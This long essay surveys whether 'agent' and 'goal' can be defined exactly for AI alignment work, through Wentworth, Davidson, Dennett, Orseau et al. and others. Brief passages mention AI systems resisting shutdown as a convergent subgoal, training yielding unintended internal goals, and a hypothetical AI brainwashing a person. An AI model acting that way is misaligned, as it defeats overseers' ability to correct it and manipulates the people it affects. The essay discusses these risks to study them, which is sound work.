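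Wentworth thinks that some concepts have what he calls a True Name, a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended however hard anyone optimizes against it. He therefore disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure is an imperfect proxy and that Goodhart's law is inescapable. In his example, electronic equipment gives off a faint radio signal, and the engineers want to be sure that an eavesdropper cannot use it to learn about the signals inside. They design the equipment so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal signals, but an eavesdropper with better statistics extracts the information anyway. If the engineers had instead required zero mutual information, the eavesdropper would have learned nothing from the radio signal.

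For example, let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio signal Y be X². Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and it is zero when the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Here the product XY is X³, which equals X for all three values. Since X averages 0, the average of XY and the product of the averages are both 0, so the correlation is zero.

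But an eavesdropper who receives Y = 0 knows that X is 0, and one who receives Y = 1 knows that X is either −1 or 1. Without the radio, a guess about X is right one time in three. With it, the guess is right every time Y is 0 and half the time when Y is 1, which comes to

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, in Shannon's bits. Three equally likely values of X give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty at the start. If Y is 0, no uncertainty remains. If Y is 1, which happens two times in three, two equally likely values remain, and that is 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 2/3 of a bit, so X and Y share

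1.585 − 0.667 ≈ 0.92 bits.

When the mutual information between X and Y is zero, learning Y doesn't change the probability of any value of X, so no calculation with Y can improve a guess about X.

The guarantee covers only what the eavesdropper learns from the radio. Suppose the secret is a single bit, the radio emits an unrelated random bit, and the equipment draws extra power exactly when the two differ. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, neither the radio signal nor the power draw alone has any mutual information with the secret, but someone who monitors both can work it out every time. The engineers would have to apply the definition jointly to everything an eavesdropper can observe. A definition of "goal" might need similar care, since researchers who applied it to one part of an AI system at a time could miss a goal that depended on several parts.

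The example is also favourable because the engineers want the quantity to be zero. Mutual information counts bits regardless of their importance, so a one-bit leak might reveal a trivial detail or the fact that an army is about to attack. This difference does not matter if nothing leaks. Alignment researchers usually want to know which goals a system has as well as whether it has any, so they would need more than a test for zero.

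### When a rough definition fails

According to Wentworth, researchers who had True Names for "optimizer" and "goal" could inspect a trained AI system and see whether it contained an optimizer with a goal its developers never intended. This argument rests mainly on practical need. The strength of that need depends on whether rough definitions fail under optimization pressure, and Wentworth supports the claim that they do with examples rather than a proof.

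*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) investigates when such failures happen, using a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020). In the model, the world has several features, such as happiness and beauty, and raising any of them uses up limited resources. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because lowering an omitted feature frees resources to raise one that the proxy counts.

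This can still leave the world better off than it was. In one of Neth's examples, happiness x and beauty y cannot fall below 0, limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20, and true utility is x + y. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximizes happiness alone ends up with 4.25 of it and no beauty. That total is lower than the 6 of a world that began with 3 of each, but slightly higher than the 4 of a world that began with 2 of each.

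Neth therefore looks for a condition that guarantees harm. His main proposal is that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every possible world where it falls to its minimum is worse than the starting point. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually does worse than leaving things alone, though the result does not establish how soon. This supports Goodhart's law for proxies that omit something important enough, a narrower claim than Wentworth's.

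Neth's paper gives no reason to think agency has an exact definition. He starts by assuming a function and a process that maximizes it, and sets aside whether AI systems fit that description. If anything, he is pessimistic about exact formulations of value, because he thinks true utility is often too complicated to write down and use. He considers one alternative, which is to optimize a proxy only until things start to get worse. People who could do this reliably would have less need for a True Name, but they would have to notice the decline in time, and the AI system would have to let them switch it off.

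Neth's proxies stand in for what people value. A definition of "goal" would face a different problem if developers used it to choose between AI systems. Suppose only 1 candidate system in 100 is free of harmful goals, and a test based on a rough definition catches 95% of the harmful systems. Out of 10,000 candidates, all 100 harmless ones pass the test, and so do 495 of the 9,900 harmful ones. Although the test is right about 95% of the time, a developer who picks a passing system at random has about a five in six chance of picking a harmful one.

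So the argument for True Names also relies on an extensional target, since the definition has to sort systems correctly, including strange ones its writers never considered. Wentworth suggests that researchers should show, both mathematically and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. That gives experiments a larger role than they have in Altair's current work.

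### Turing's actual problem

Altair supports the comparison with computability by saying that Turing was trying to understand computation "so that we could actually build better computers". Two commenters doubted this, and they were right about the 1936 paper. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing developed the theory to solve the Entscheidungsproblem. Altair replied that he was not very confident of his claim.

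Much of the analogy still holds. Altair's main point was that someone with the right experience can analyse an informal concept without doing experiments, and Turing did that, whatever his purpose. The correction slightly strengthens the analogy, because Turing's experience was of people calculating, which is as ordinary as our experience of people pursuing goals.

But Turing is no longer an example of someone who made a concept exact in order to build something. Logicians also knew fairly precisely from the Entscheidungsproblem what a definition had to do, and agent foundations has no single problem of that kind. Shannon is a better precedent because he had an engineering problem, but his engineers already had telephone lines on which to count errors. By contrast, Altair wrote in August 2025 that existing AI models did not display the phenomenon he was trying to understand.

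A closer parallel is in the claims people want to prove. The proof about the Entscheidungsproblem had to cover every possible procedure, and a proof that an AI system has no goal that conflicts with its users' interests would have to cover every possible goal, including ones nobody had thought of. This seems to me the best reason to take computability as a model, though neither Altair nor Wentworth puts it this way.

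### Is computability a one-off?

An anonymous commenter on *Agent foundations* objects that the theory of computation may be "sort of a one-off" in how neatly people could formalize it. The commenter quotes Connor Leahy, an AI safety researcher, who doubts that a word like "metaphilosophy" refers to anything coherent and makes a similar comparison with consciousness. Such concepts also make intuitive sense to many people, but nobody has formalized them well. Comparing agency with computation therefore assumes that agency is one of the concepts that can be formalized neatly. The commenter adds that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the much larger amount that did not.

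Another commenter answers by listing basic ideas that came from thinking about first principles, including Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, formal logic, information theory and Schrödinger's prediction that the material of heredity would be an "aperiodic crystal". This commenter argues that most experiments fail too, so a high failure rate is no reason to reject an approach whose successes are so valuable. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had earlier argued against expecting such a theory of rationality, wrote in the same discussion that he had largely changed his mind.

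The list shows that computability is not unique, as do the histories of limits and probability. It is much weaker evidence about the odds for agency, because nobody has counted the failures. The first commenter replied that scientists checked these ideas against experiments and corrected or abandoned many others. That fits the physics on the list, but it fits logic and Turing's machines poorly, since people accepted those mainly because of arguments and proofs. The two sides disagree about whether agency resembles the physics or the logic.

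A third commenter suggests that the theory of agents could instead turn out like the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some things but have to observe or simulate the rest. For example, biologists found that an animal's energy use rises more slowly than its weight, in a fairly regular pattern known as Kleiber's law. Theorists later set out to explain this pattern and derived it from the networks that carry resources around the body.

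At least one commenter, who has a background in mathematics, has tried to connect this kind of theory with existing AI. He predicted that language models would, without extra training, do reasonably well at predicting data from an idealized source that mathematicians use in learning theory, and he later reported that they apparently do. He called the connection "very loose", and it concerns prediction rather than the pursuit of goals, so it is modest evidence for a mathematical theory of agency.

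A different problem with Wentworth's argument is that needing an exact concept does not show that one exists. Scientists had a use for Carnap's degree of confirmation, and it still failed. Wentworth says that the True Name of human values might solve part of the alignment problem "insofar as such a thing exists". He also mentions substitutes for exact concepts, such as competition and reputation, which lead factories to make good nails without anyone defining a good nail. He points out that people used secure codes before they could prove them secure, though they made disastrous mistakes with other codes. He wants exact concepts in alignment because a mistake there might go unnoticed until it was too late to correct.

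He does offer some grounds for optimism. If one formulation works across many different cases, researchers should be able to reach it by studying different kinds of agent. Something like this happened with computability, when Church, Gödel and Turing started from different ideas and defined the same set of functions. Mathematical theories of agents already exist, but researchers have not shown that they agree about which systems are agents.

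*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a June 2026 reply marked as under major revision, asks what it would take to show that the search is hopeless. It objects that people give up on the problem without a principled reason to think it insoluble. Its model for such a reason is Kant's argument about proofs of God's existence. On its reading, Kant listed every possible concept of God, from the most abstract to the least, and argued that each had too little content to support a proof. Someone might try to do the same for agency.

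Computability passes this test at several levels. At the most abstract level, the concept has enough content to prove that Turing's and Church's definitions pick out the same functions. Below that, one can ask how many steps a computation takes, then which computations are practical in our universe, then what an actual chip does. Answers at one level don't settle the questions at the next. For example, a method that takes 10³⁰ × n steps for an input of length n counts as efficient in theory because the number of steps grows only in proportion to the input's length, but no existing computer could finish it.

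Experiments with thermometers helped scientists settle the concept of temperature, which suggests that a theory of agency could succeed without working at the most abstract level, where experiments are irrelevant. The difficulty may be finding a level at which the definition of agency has enough content. A definition broad enough to cover a mouse, a person and an AI system might imply very little about whether the AI system would let people switch it off. A definition that did imply something about this might have to mention how people build and train such systems, so it would not be independent of the substrate in the way that Altair hopes.

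## The case that agency depends on interpretation and norms

Other arguments would apply even if researchers found a level of description at which agency had plenty of content. According to these arguments, people who call a system an agent are making sense of its behaviour as a whole, partly by their own standards, which makes "agent" an interpretive concept. If those standards include what it is rational or correct to do, the concept is also normative. Either feature might seem to rule out an exact definition.

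### Davidson on reasons and laws

The philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) argued in 1970 that no exact laws connect the mental with the physical. His argument concerns beliefs, desires and intentions, not pains or tickles, and it begins with how we work out what someone else thinks and wants.

Suppose a woman takes an umbrella when she leaves home. She might expect rain and want to stay dry, expect strong sun and want shade, or believe the umbrella is a friend's and want to return it. Her action is evidence for a desire only if we assume something about her beliefs, and vice versa, so we have to ascribe the two together.

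Many combinations would fit, so we need a standard for choosing between them. Davidson held that we assume a person's beliefs are mostly consistent and her actions mostly make sense in light of them. If we learn that she had just heard a forecast of dry, cloudy weather, we revise our earlier ascriptions to make the whole picture more coherent. Davidson thought we have to assume this, because a creature whose supposed beliefs and desires had no rational connection with one another would not have beliefs or desires at all. Brink (2012), in *The Role of Normativity and Rationality in Establishing Mental Anomalism*, argues that nobody can understand Davidson's conclusion without this ideal of rationality.

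Physics has basic principles of its own. Measuring length, for instance, requires assuming that "longer" puts rods in a consistent order. But physicists don't correct their measurements by standards of rationality. Suppose someone proposed a law that everyone in a certain brain state believes it is raining. We might meet a person in that state whose words, actions and other beliefs made sense only if she thought it was dry. The law would then conflict with our best interpretation of her. Davidson concluded that no strict laws, meaning laws without exceptions, link mental descriptions to physical ones.

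Donald Davidson concluded that mental events are physical events under another description. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains, he based this on three claims: no strict law mentions beliefs or desires, mental and physical events cause one another, and a strict law covers every case of cause and effect. The strict laws that cover causation between mental and physical events must therefore describe the mental events in physical terms, which makes them physical events.

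None of this rules out an exact definition of agency. Logicians defined computability even though no strict law of physics picks out the things that can add, which include brass wheels, silicon chips and clerks with pencils. Davidson's argument is a bigger problem for Wentworth's hope that researchers could look inside a trained AI system and find its goals. If the argument extends to such systems, no rule that mentions only their internal states will identify their goals in every case. Researchers would also have to consider which goals make sense of the system's behaviour.

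Davidson also found a gap in one natural definition of acting for a goal. A man who moves his hand may want to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and wave to a friend, yet move it for only one of these reasons. Davidson answered that the man acted for the reason that caused the movement, so an interpretation can make sense of an action and still be wrong. But in one of Davidson's examples, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that he could let go. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His belief and desire caused the movement and would also make sense of it, but he did not let go on purpose. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out how a belief and a desire must cause an action for the action to be intentional.

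One can accept Davidson's account of interpretation without the rest of his theory. Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, abandons the claim about laws and physical events but keeps the view that mental content depends on interpretation. This leaves open how far we must use our own, perhaps parochial, standards of rationality when we explain what other people do, a question that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* finds behind much of this debate. If competent interpreters share enough of these standards, they will still agree on most cases.

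### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) also started from interpretation, but he put more weight on prediction. He described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one would calculate the state of every circuit. From the design stance, one would rely on what the program is supposed to do. From the intentional stance, one would treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows the opponent's queen is undefended, and so predict that it will take the queen. On this view, an agent is any system whose behaviour one can reliably predict from the intentional stance.

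The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that a being who could calculate every physical cause would not need the intentional stance, which suggests that beliefs and desires are only shortcuts for creatures like us. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* recounts Dennett's reply that such a being would miss something real. Suppose a traveller buys a train ticket from a machine. The being could predict every movement of her fingers, and also that she would have gone to the counter if the machine had been broken. But unless it thought of her as wanting a ticket, it would not see what the two cases have in common.

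Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends this reply with a much simpler kind of pattern. He used a program to print six rectangles, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the rows together form five black squares. The program also added random errors, more in some rectangles than in others. Transmitting a rectangle dot by dot takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, describing the squares and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits, because ten bits are enough to identify one dot among 900 and the list therefore takes about 90. In the noisiest rectangle, the list of exceptions is so long that this method saves nothing. Dennett proposes that data contain a real pattern if they have a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

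Observers differ in which patterns they notice. People who can see the squares at a glance would probably miss them if the same data appeared as a string of digits. But whether a shorter description exists does not depend on the observer. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires are real in the same way, as patterns in behaviour that let us predict a great deal from little information.

This is a good answer to the objection that agency exists only in the observer's interpretation, but it does not guarantee a single correct interpretation, because two different descriptions of the same data can both be shorter than the full list. Dennett accepted that two accounts of someone's beliefs and desires might explain her whole history equally well, and that no deeper fact would then settle which was right. His view is therefore more compatible with an exact concept of "agent" than with an exact answer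 to "what is its goal?"

The test also needs to limit how people may translate a system's states into a pattern, because a contrived enough translation can find almost any pattern in almost any system. Millhouse (2021) proposes that a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can do the translating. The trick notation that Rescorla used against Turing would fail this requirement, since no program could translate it. Rescorla thought it circular to explain computability by requiring a mechanical translation. A definition of agency avoids that circularity because it can take computability as already defined.

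*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, by the pseudonymous jbkjr (2021), recommends Dennett's view as the foundation of what we mean by "agent". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that the view explains the human concept well but cannot support arguments about AI risk. Even if the intentional stance has predicted an AI system's behaviour so far, he asked why we should expect it to keep doing so in circumstances nobody has observed, such as those in which the system could cause human extinction. jbkjr answered that a good model should also work in new circumstances, but agreed that expecting this requires further assumptions about the system's architecture. Dennett's account may therefore explain what an agent is without giving researchers much reason to think a particular system will remain one.

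### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns a version of Dennett's idea into a calculation. It compares two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A device hypothesis gives a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating". An agent hypothesis gives a goal and predicts that the system will usually choose the best actions for reaching it. Each kind starts with a probability of 1/2, and Bayes' rule then gives a higher probability to whichever kind better predicted the observed behaviour.

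Take the mouse at the fork. Let the device hypothesis be that it turns left with probability 0.9, and the agent hypothesis that it heads for the cheese with probability 0.9. As long as the cheese is on the left, the two make the same predictions, and the probabilities stay at 1/2. Now someone moves the cheese to the right, and the mouse turns right on two runs. The agent hypothesis gave this a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the device hypothesis gave it 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability that the mouse is an agent is now

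0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

The wind-up toy would have gone left both times, and its probability of being an agent would have fallen to about 0.01.

Orseau and colleagues tested many device hypotheses and many agent hypotheses on an object moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its own last move and whatever is in front of it, while an agent tries to reach one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. The method classified an object that ran in circles for 25 steps as a device, at odds of more than 200 million to one, and one that went straight to a balloon as an agent, at about 940 to one. Another object took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it was still classified as an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach. An object that moved at random had a 92% probability of being a device, although neither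 kind of hypothesis predicted its path well. Because the method only compares the two kinds, someone must also check how well they predicted to find out whether both are poor descriptions.

The results depend on several choices, including the starting probability. If we had started with a 1% probability that the mouse was an agent, the two right turns would have raised it to about 45%, not 99%. This difference matters little, because two more right turns would raise the probability above 98%.

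The list of hypotheses matters more. One object in the experiments headed for a balloon and then turned towards another. When the list included agents that could switch goals, the object's path favoured "agent" by about 700 trillion to one. When it included only agents with a single fixed goal, the same path favoured "device" by about a trillion to one.

Observation also cannot separate some hypotheses. The device description "it turns towards the smell of cheese" may predict exactly the same behaviour as "it wants the cheese". The choice then depends on which description seems simpler. Orseau and colleagues think that a thermostat is on the borderline because its two descriptions are about equally simple. For the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves, the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

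If simplicity is measured by the length of a computer program, and the device hypotheses include every program, some of them will work out the best actions for reaching a goal and output them. Evidence can then favour "agent" only up to a fixed limit, however long anyone watches. Orseau and colleagues considered penalizing programs that take a long time to run. But their agent hypotheses would not be penalized for the time spent planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggested giving goals less weight at the start. For example, a goal that takes 10 bits to describe would have a weight of 2⁻²⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰. The system being studied does not determine the size of this correction.

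Carnap's degrees of confirmation had a similar weakness. But the calculation makes an interpretive concept exact given stated assumptions, so two people who disagree about whether a system is an agent can find out which assumption they disagree about. Orseau and colleagues did not test whether the results match human judgements, but suggested doing so in further work.

### Agency relative to a frame

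The calculation assumes that someone has already decided where the system ends and what its inputs and outputs are. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that judging whether something is an agent requires this choice and three others, and that all four are arbitrary. They call the four choices a reference frame. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

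The boundary is the least troubling of these. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person uses it. One can also treat a whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers, and the best policy may differ between the two. But drawing a different boundary arguably means asking about a different system. Abel and colleagues recognize this objection and do not rely on the boundary alone.

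Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, while a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its fall. In less obvious cases, one reasonable set of variables may reveal an agent where another does not. Whether a system is adaptive also depends on what we count as adaptation. A rule that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

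Goals cause the most trouble, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° behaves as if that were its goal. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that gives every outcome a value of 0 fits all possible behaviour, because it makes no action better than any other. Researchers exclude such goals by adding a principle, for instance that simpler goals are more likely, and Abel and colleagues count this principle as part of the frame.

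They have not yet defined frames mathematically or proved their claim, and they describe both as natural next steps. Even if they succeed, a concept that is relative to a frame can be exact. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h has a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Physicists have a rule for converting speeds from one frame to another, but there is no similar rule for agency. Without one, two people who use different frames may be unable to tell whether they really disagree.

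"Arbitrary" also seems too strong. People can write numbers in many notations, but the usable ones all give the same computable functions. Reasonable frames for agency might likewise all give the same answers. Abel and colleagues mention that we could choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain behaviour, as Dennett's view suggests. Their examples of doubtful goals are thermostats and rocks, and they do not show that two frames chosen this way would disagree about a mouse.

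### Normative concepts with exact definitions

Norms come into this debate twice, in Davidson's ideal of rationality and in the judgement that some goals are meaningful and others trivial. But some normative concepts already have exact definitions. To call an argument valid is to assess someone's reasoning, and logicians define a valid argument as one whose conclusion is true under every interpretation that makes its premises true. "If it rained, the street is wet; it rained; so the street is wet" is valid. "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" is not, because someone may have washed the street.

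Logicians defined exactly when a conclusion follows from premises, but the definition does not settle what a reasoner should believe. Someone who finds that her beliefs imply something absurd can accept the absurdity or give up one of the beliefs, and both responses are consistent with logic.

Rational preference is closer to agency. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated a few axioms for preferences, and in 1947 they published a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if to maximize expected utility. One axiom is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose someone instead prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she starts with C, she will pay a penny to exchange it for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C, which leaves her with C again and three pennies less.

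Philosophers and economists still argue over whether rationality requires all of the axioms, but the theorem is exact either way. A normative concept can therefore have an exact definition, though it may have several that conflict with one another, as fairness does.

Davidson's argument still has some force here, because the axioms apply only after someone has decided how to describe the options. A polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but refuses one when it is the last. She seems to prefer an apple to nothing and nothing to an apple. The inconsistency disappears if we distinguish taking an apple from taking the last apple. But if we allow every possible distinction, any series of choices becomes consistent. We therefore have to judge which differences a reasonable person could care about, and the axioms contain no rule for deciding this.

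### Norms from self-maintenance

Formal definitions of agency often leave open where goals come from. The working definition in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), for example, allows any agent to have any goal. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, try to find norms in the organism itself, so that an observer does not have to supply them.

They begin with the fact that living things, unlike rocks and cars, keep themselves going. An organism uses energy to build and repair the parts that let it obtain and use energy. Its liver and lungs can maintain themselves only if the heart pumps blood, and the heart depends on them in turn. A heart that pumps too slowly is therefore failing by a standard that comes from the rest of the body. A rival theory derives such standards from evolution, defining the heart's function as whatever effect led natural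 selection to preserve hearts.

Barandiaran and Rama extend this idea from organs to behaviour. A habit maintains itself, somewhat as a river deepens the bed that guides it. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject, but a large web of interdependent habits must meet certain conditions to survive. An action can help maintain this web or damage it, and so can go well or badly by the web's own standard. They set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The system has to begin an action in relation to a goal, adjust to disturbances or try other strategies, and end appropriately, by recognizing success, persisting, or giving up for a sensible reason. A mouse plausibly meets all three, while a wind-up toy that runs past the cheese until its spring unwinds does not.

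The main example is an error infants make. An adult repeatedly hides a toy at place A, where the infant finds it, and then hides it at place B while the infant watches. Many infants still reach for A. On this account, the infant is pursuing a goal and makes a real mistake, because different parts of its organization conflict.

The self-maintenance account is a serious attempt to explain how a system could fail by its own standards, but it still requires some choices. Some whirlpools and chemical reactions also sustain themselves for a time, so one has to decide how much organization is enough. The evolutionary theory may also give different norms for the same behaviour. A chess program does nothing to maintain itself, so a definition based on self-maintenance might exclude it however well it plays. That may be right for biology, but alignment researchers would then need another word for the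 systems that concern them.

### Agency and manipulation

A May 2026 post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that the ordinary concept of agency is mistaken as well as vague. When we watch someone drink coffee, we cannot predict each movement of her arm, but we can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth. The post suggests that we explain this by imagining an uncaused will inside her. The more we learn about the real causes of her choices, such as hormones, upbringing or advertising, the less room there seems to be for this will. The post tentatively concludes that agency has no True Name, Wentworth's term for a definition that survives optimization, or at least none that would help with alignment.

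The post also describes a possible answer. An observer who could follow every particle in a gas would not need temperature, yet physicists define temperature exactly. Perhaps agency could also be defined exactly and still depend on what an observer cannot predict. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, has explored one such definition, in which something is an agent if we can predict the outcome of its behaviour better than the steps that lead there.

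The author replies that such a definition would not separate good advice from manipulation. Suppose an AI system brainwashes a man into wanting as many paperclips as possible, and he carries out a clever plan to make them. He would still be an agent in Demski's sense, because observers could predict the paperclips but not the plan. But most people would think he had lost his agency in a more important sense. This suggests that "agent" may be easier to make exact than "respecting someone's agency", which requires judging which influences on a person's desires are acceptable.

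Wentworth disagrees. He suggests in a comment that a general intelligence solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones and assigning them to different parts of itself. The system would work badly if the part working on one subgoal could take over the others, so he argues that any capable system must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. This mechanism could provide a natural definition of non-manipulation, though Wentworth calls his argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it does not describe the definition. Other commenters doubt that brains divide up problems in this way. Even if they do, a rule that stops the parts of one mind from manipulating one another might not be the rule people want between a person and an AI system.

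### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo gave a different reason for doubt in 2018, based on complexity. He thought that intelligence and rationality were more like biological fitness, and that his opponents in agent foundations treated them like momentum. Momentum is mass times velocity, but fitness, or success at reproducing, has no such simple formula. Working out an animal's fitness from more basic facts would require describing its genes, its body and its whole environment.

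Demski replied that he also thought rationality was more like fitness, but that this was no reason to stop. He argued that biologists needed a theory of evolution to explain the similarities they saw across many animals, even though fitness was messy. A critic answered that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that take them, not the mathematics of fitness.

Ngo then restated his view by distinguishing knowing how something works from knowing what it is. People knew how voltage, current and resistance were related before they knew that electricity in a wire is a flow of electrons. He agreed that researchers eventually need both kinds of knowledge about intelligence. But he doubted that studying perfect rationality would tell them what intelligence is, since biologists did not discover evolution by imagining a perfectly fit organism, an idea that may not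 even make sense. Demski responded that much of agent foundations starts from ideal rationality to find out what changes when reasoners have limited time and memory. Ngo has since largely changed his mind about the prospects for such a theory, but the comparison with fitness is still useful.

Biologists have exact laws about fitness even without a formula for it. Suppose two variants of a gene are equally common, and carriers of the first leave 1.1 offspring for every 1 left by carriers of the second. In a simple model, the first variant's share of the next generation is

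(0.5 × 1.1) ÷ (0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.52.

The same equation applies to both bacteria and beetles, but it does not include what makes the first variant fitter. To find that out, biologists have to study the organism and where it lives. A theory of agency could have the same form. It could have exact theorems about how a system with a given goal will behave, but no general formula for working out which goal a particular system has.

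## The case for several partial definitions

Biologists have no agreed definition of life. A virus has genes and evolves, but it can reproduce only inside a cell. A mule eats, grows and heals, but it almost never has offspring. Biologists can study both without first settling what "life" means, because they have separate concepts of metabolism, reproduction and evolution. Agency might turn out the same way. "Agent" would then need several definitions, each for different purposes, a possibility people overlook when they argue over whether it has one exact definition or none.

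### Agency and life

The title of Cole Wyeth's *We are confused about agency* (2026) is a common slogan in agent foundations, usually offered as a reason to delay AI development until researchers have done certain mathematics. Wyeth, who works in the field, is about 65% confident that the slogan is wrong. By "confused" he means lacking even the right concepts for discussing something. But decision theory, economics, game theory and learning theory all study agents, and they share powerful concepts such as probability. He thinks existing knowledge is very likely enough to explicate most of the concepts researchers need, although one person would struggle to learn enough about each field to see how the fields fit together.

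He compares agency with life. Living things evolve by natural selection, carry genetic information in DNA and obey the laws of thermodynamics, but they also use many different mechanisms. He expects agents to be similar, with some shared principles, some hard limits and many ways of working. He calls agents an "empirical cluster" of things that share properties such as learning and planning, and he doubts that the cluster has a sharp natural boundary. When a commenter asked whether the United Kingdom is an agent, he answered that treating it as one is sometimes useful and sometimes not.

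In 2018, Richard Ngo had thought rationality too messy for a theory as clean as that of momentum, but he now argued for the other side. He replied that researchers do have a paradigm, expected utility maximization, but that its anomalies and limitations suggest a much better one remains to be found. He thought they should treat the clearest anomalies as clues. Before Einstein, someone could have denied that physicists were confused about space and time, since their equations used both concepts and made accurate predictions.

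One well-known anomaly concerns facts that follow from what a person already knows. Suppose someone bets on whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is even. The answer follows from the definition of π, so the usual theory gives "even" a probability of either 1 or 0. But a person with no way to calculate the digit would be sensible to bet at 50–50 odds. The theory describes an ideal agent with unlimited time to think, whereas every real agent is bounded, meaning it has limited time and memory.

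Wyeth answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents and that he does not expect a very clean theory of bounded ones. Researchers may need different theories for different aspects of agency. He pointed out that Einstein started from a particular problem, the fact that light has the same speed for all steadily moving observers. He added that most progress outside physics does not replace one elegant theory with another. He also thinks AI safety is more like landing on the Moon, where engineers had a definite goal and overcame the obstacles to it. A commenter replied that AI safety research has only reached the level of the rocket equation. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published that equation, which relates a rocket's speed to its fuel, more than sixty years before the landing.

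The same commenter argued that a complete theory of bounded agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits on time and memory disappear, much as relativity gives Newton's results at low speeds. Wyeth accepted this as a requirement on any clean theory, but it does not show that such a theory exists. Ngo then acknowledged that his own argument assumed one exists, and said he had not previously seen this as their main disagreement. Neither side had much evidence, and they drew different expectations from different parts of the history of science.

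Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on alignment, was willing to accept the comparison with life but drew the opposite conclusion from it. After Linnaeus classified plants and animals in the eighteenth century, a biologist could have claimed to have all the necessary concepts while knowing nothing about natural selection or gene regulation. Wyeth suspects that the present understanding of agency is more formal and more complete than biology was in 1800, though he is unsure of the history. Benson-Tilsen also denied that a messy subject must have a messy theory. A laptop's operating system must handle a keyboard, a screen, wifi and much else, but its programmers built it on clear principles, and it is far easier to understand than an equally long pile of machine code.

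This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that variety rules out deep principles. But natural selection gave biologists a unifying theory of living things without giving them a definition of life, and they still disagree about whether viruses are alive. A unifying theory of agency might also explain a lot about agents without settling which systems are agents.

### Starting from the uses

If agency needs several definitions, researchers have to decide which ones to look for. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, Adam Shimi suggests starting from what people want to use the concept for. By goal-directedness he means, roughly, the extent to which a system's behaviour results from pursuing a goal. He had earlier argued for starting from philosophical intuitions about goals, and he wrote this essay to explain why he had been wrong. He describes four uses, each of which limits how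 the concept can be defined.

Some subgoals help with almost any goal. A system that makes paperclips and a system that looks for medicines would both do better with more money, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Researchers call these convergent subgoals. Shimi wants every system that could develop such subgoals to count as goal-directed, although a goal-directed system need not develop them.

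Another use concerns goals that arise in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper, argued that training can produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, and that this goal may differ from the one its developers intended. Shimi expects some dangerous systems to have no explicit goal and to do no such search. He therefore wants a broader concept that is still narrow enough for the paper's arguments to apply to everything it covers.

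He also wants to replace the perfect policies that researchers often use as stand-ins for real ones. AlphaGo plays Go extremely well but not perfectly, and an average chess player is trying to win despite making many mistakes. This suggests to Shimi that goal-directedness has more to do with trying to reach a goal than with reaching it. He also thinks a system that does whatever its overseer would approve of should count as less goal-directed than one that maximizes some quantity. Other researchers share this intuition, but he has not found a convincing way to spell it out.

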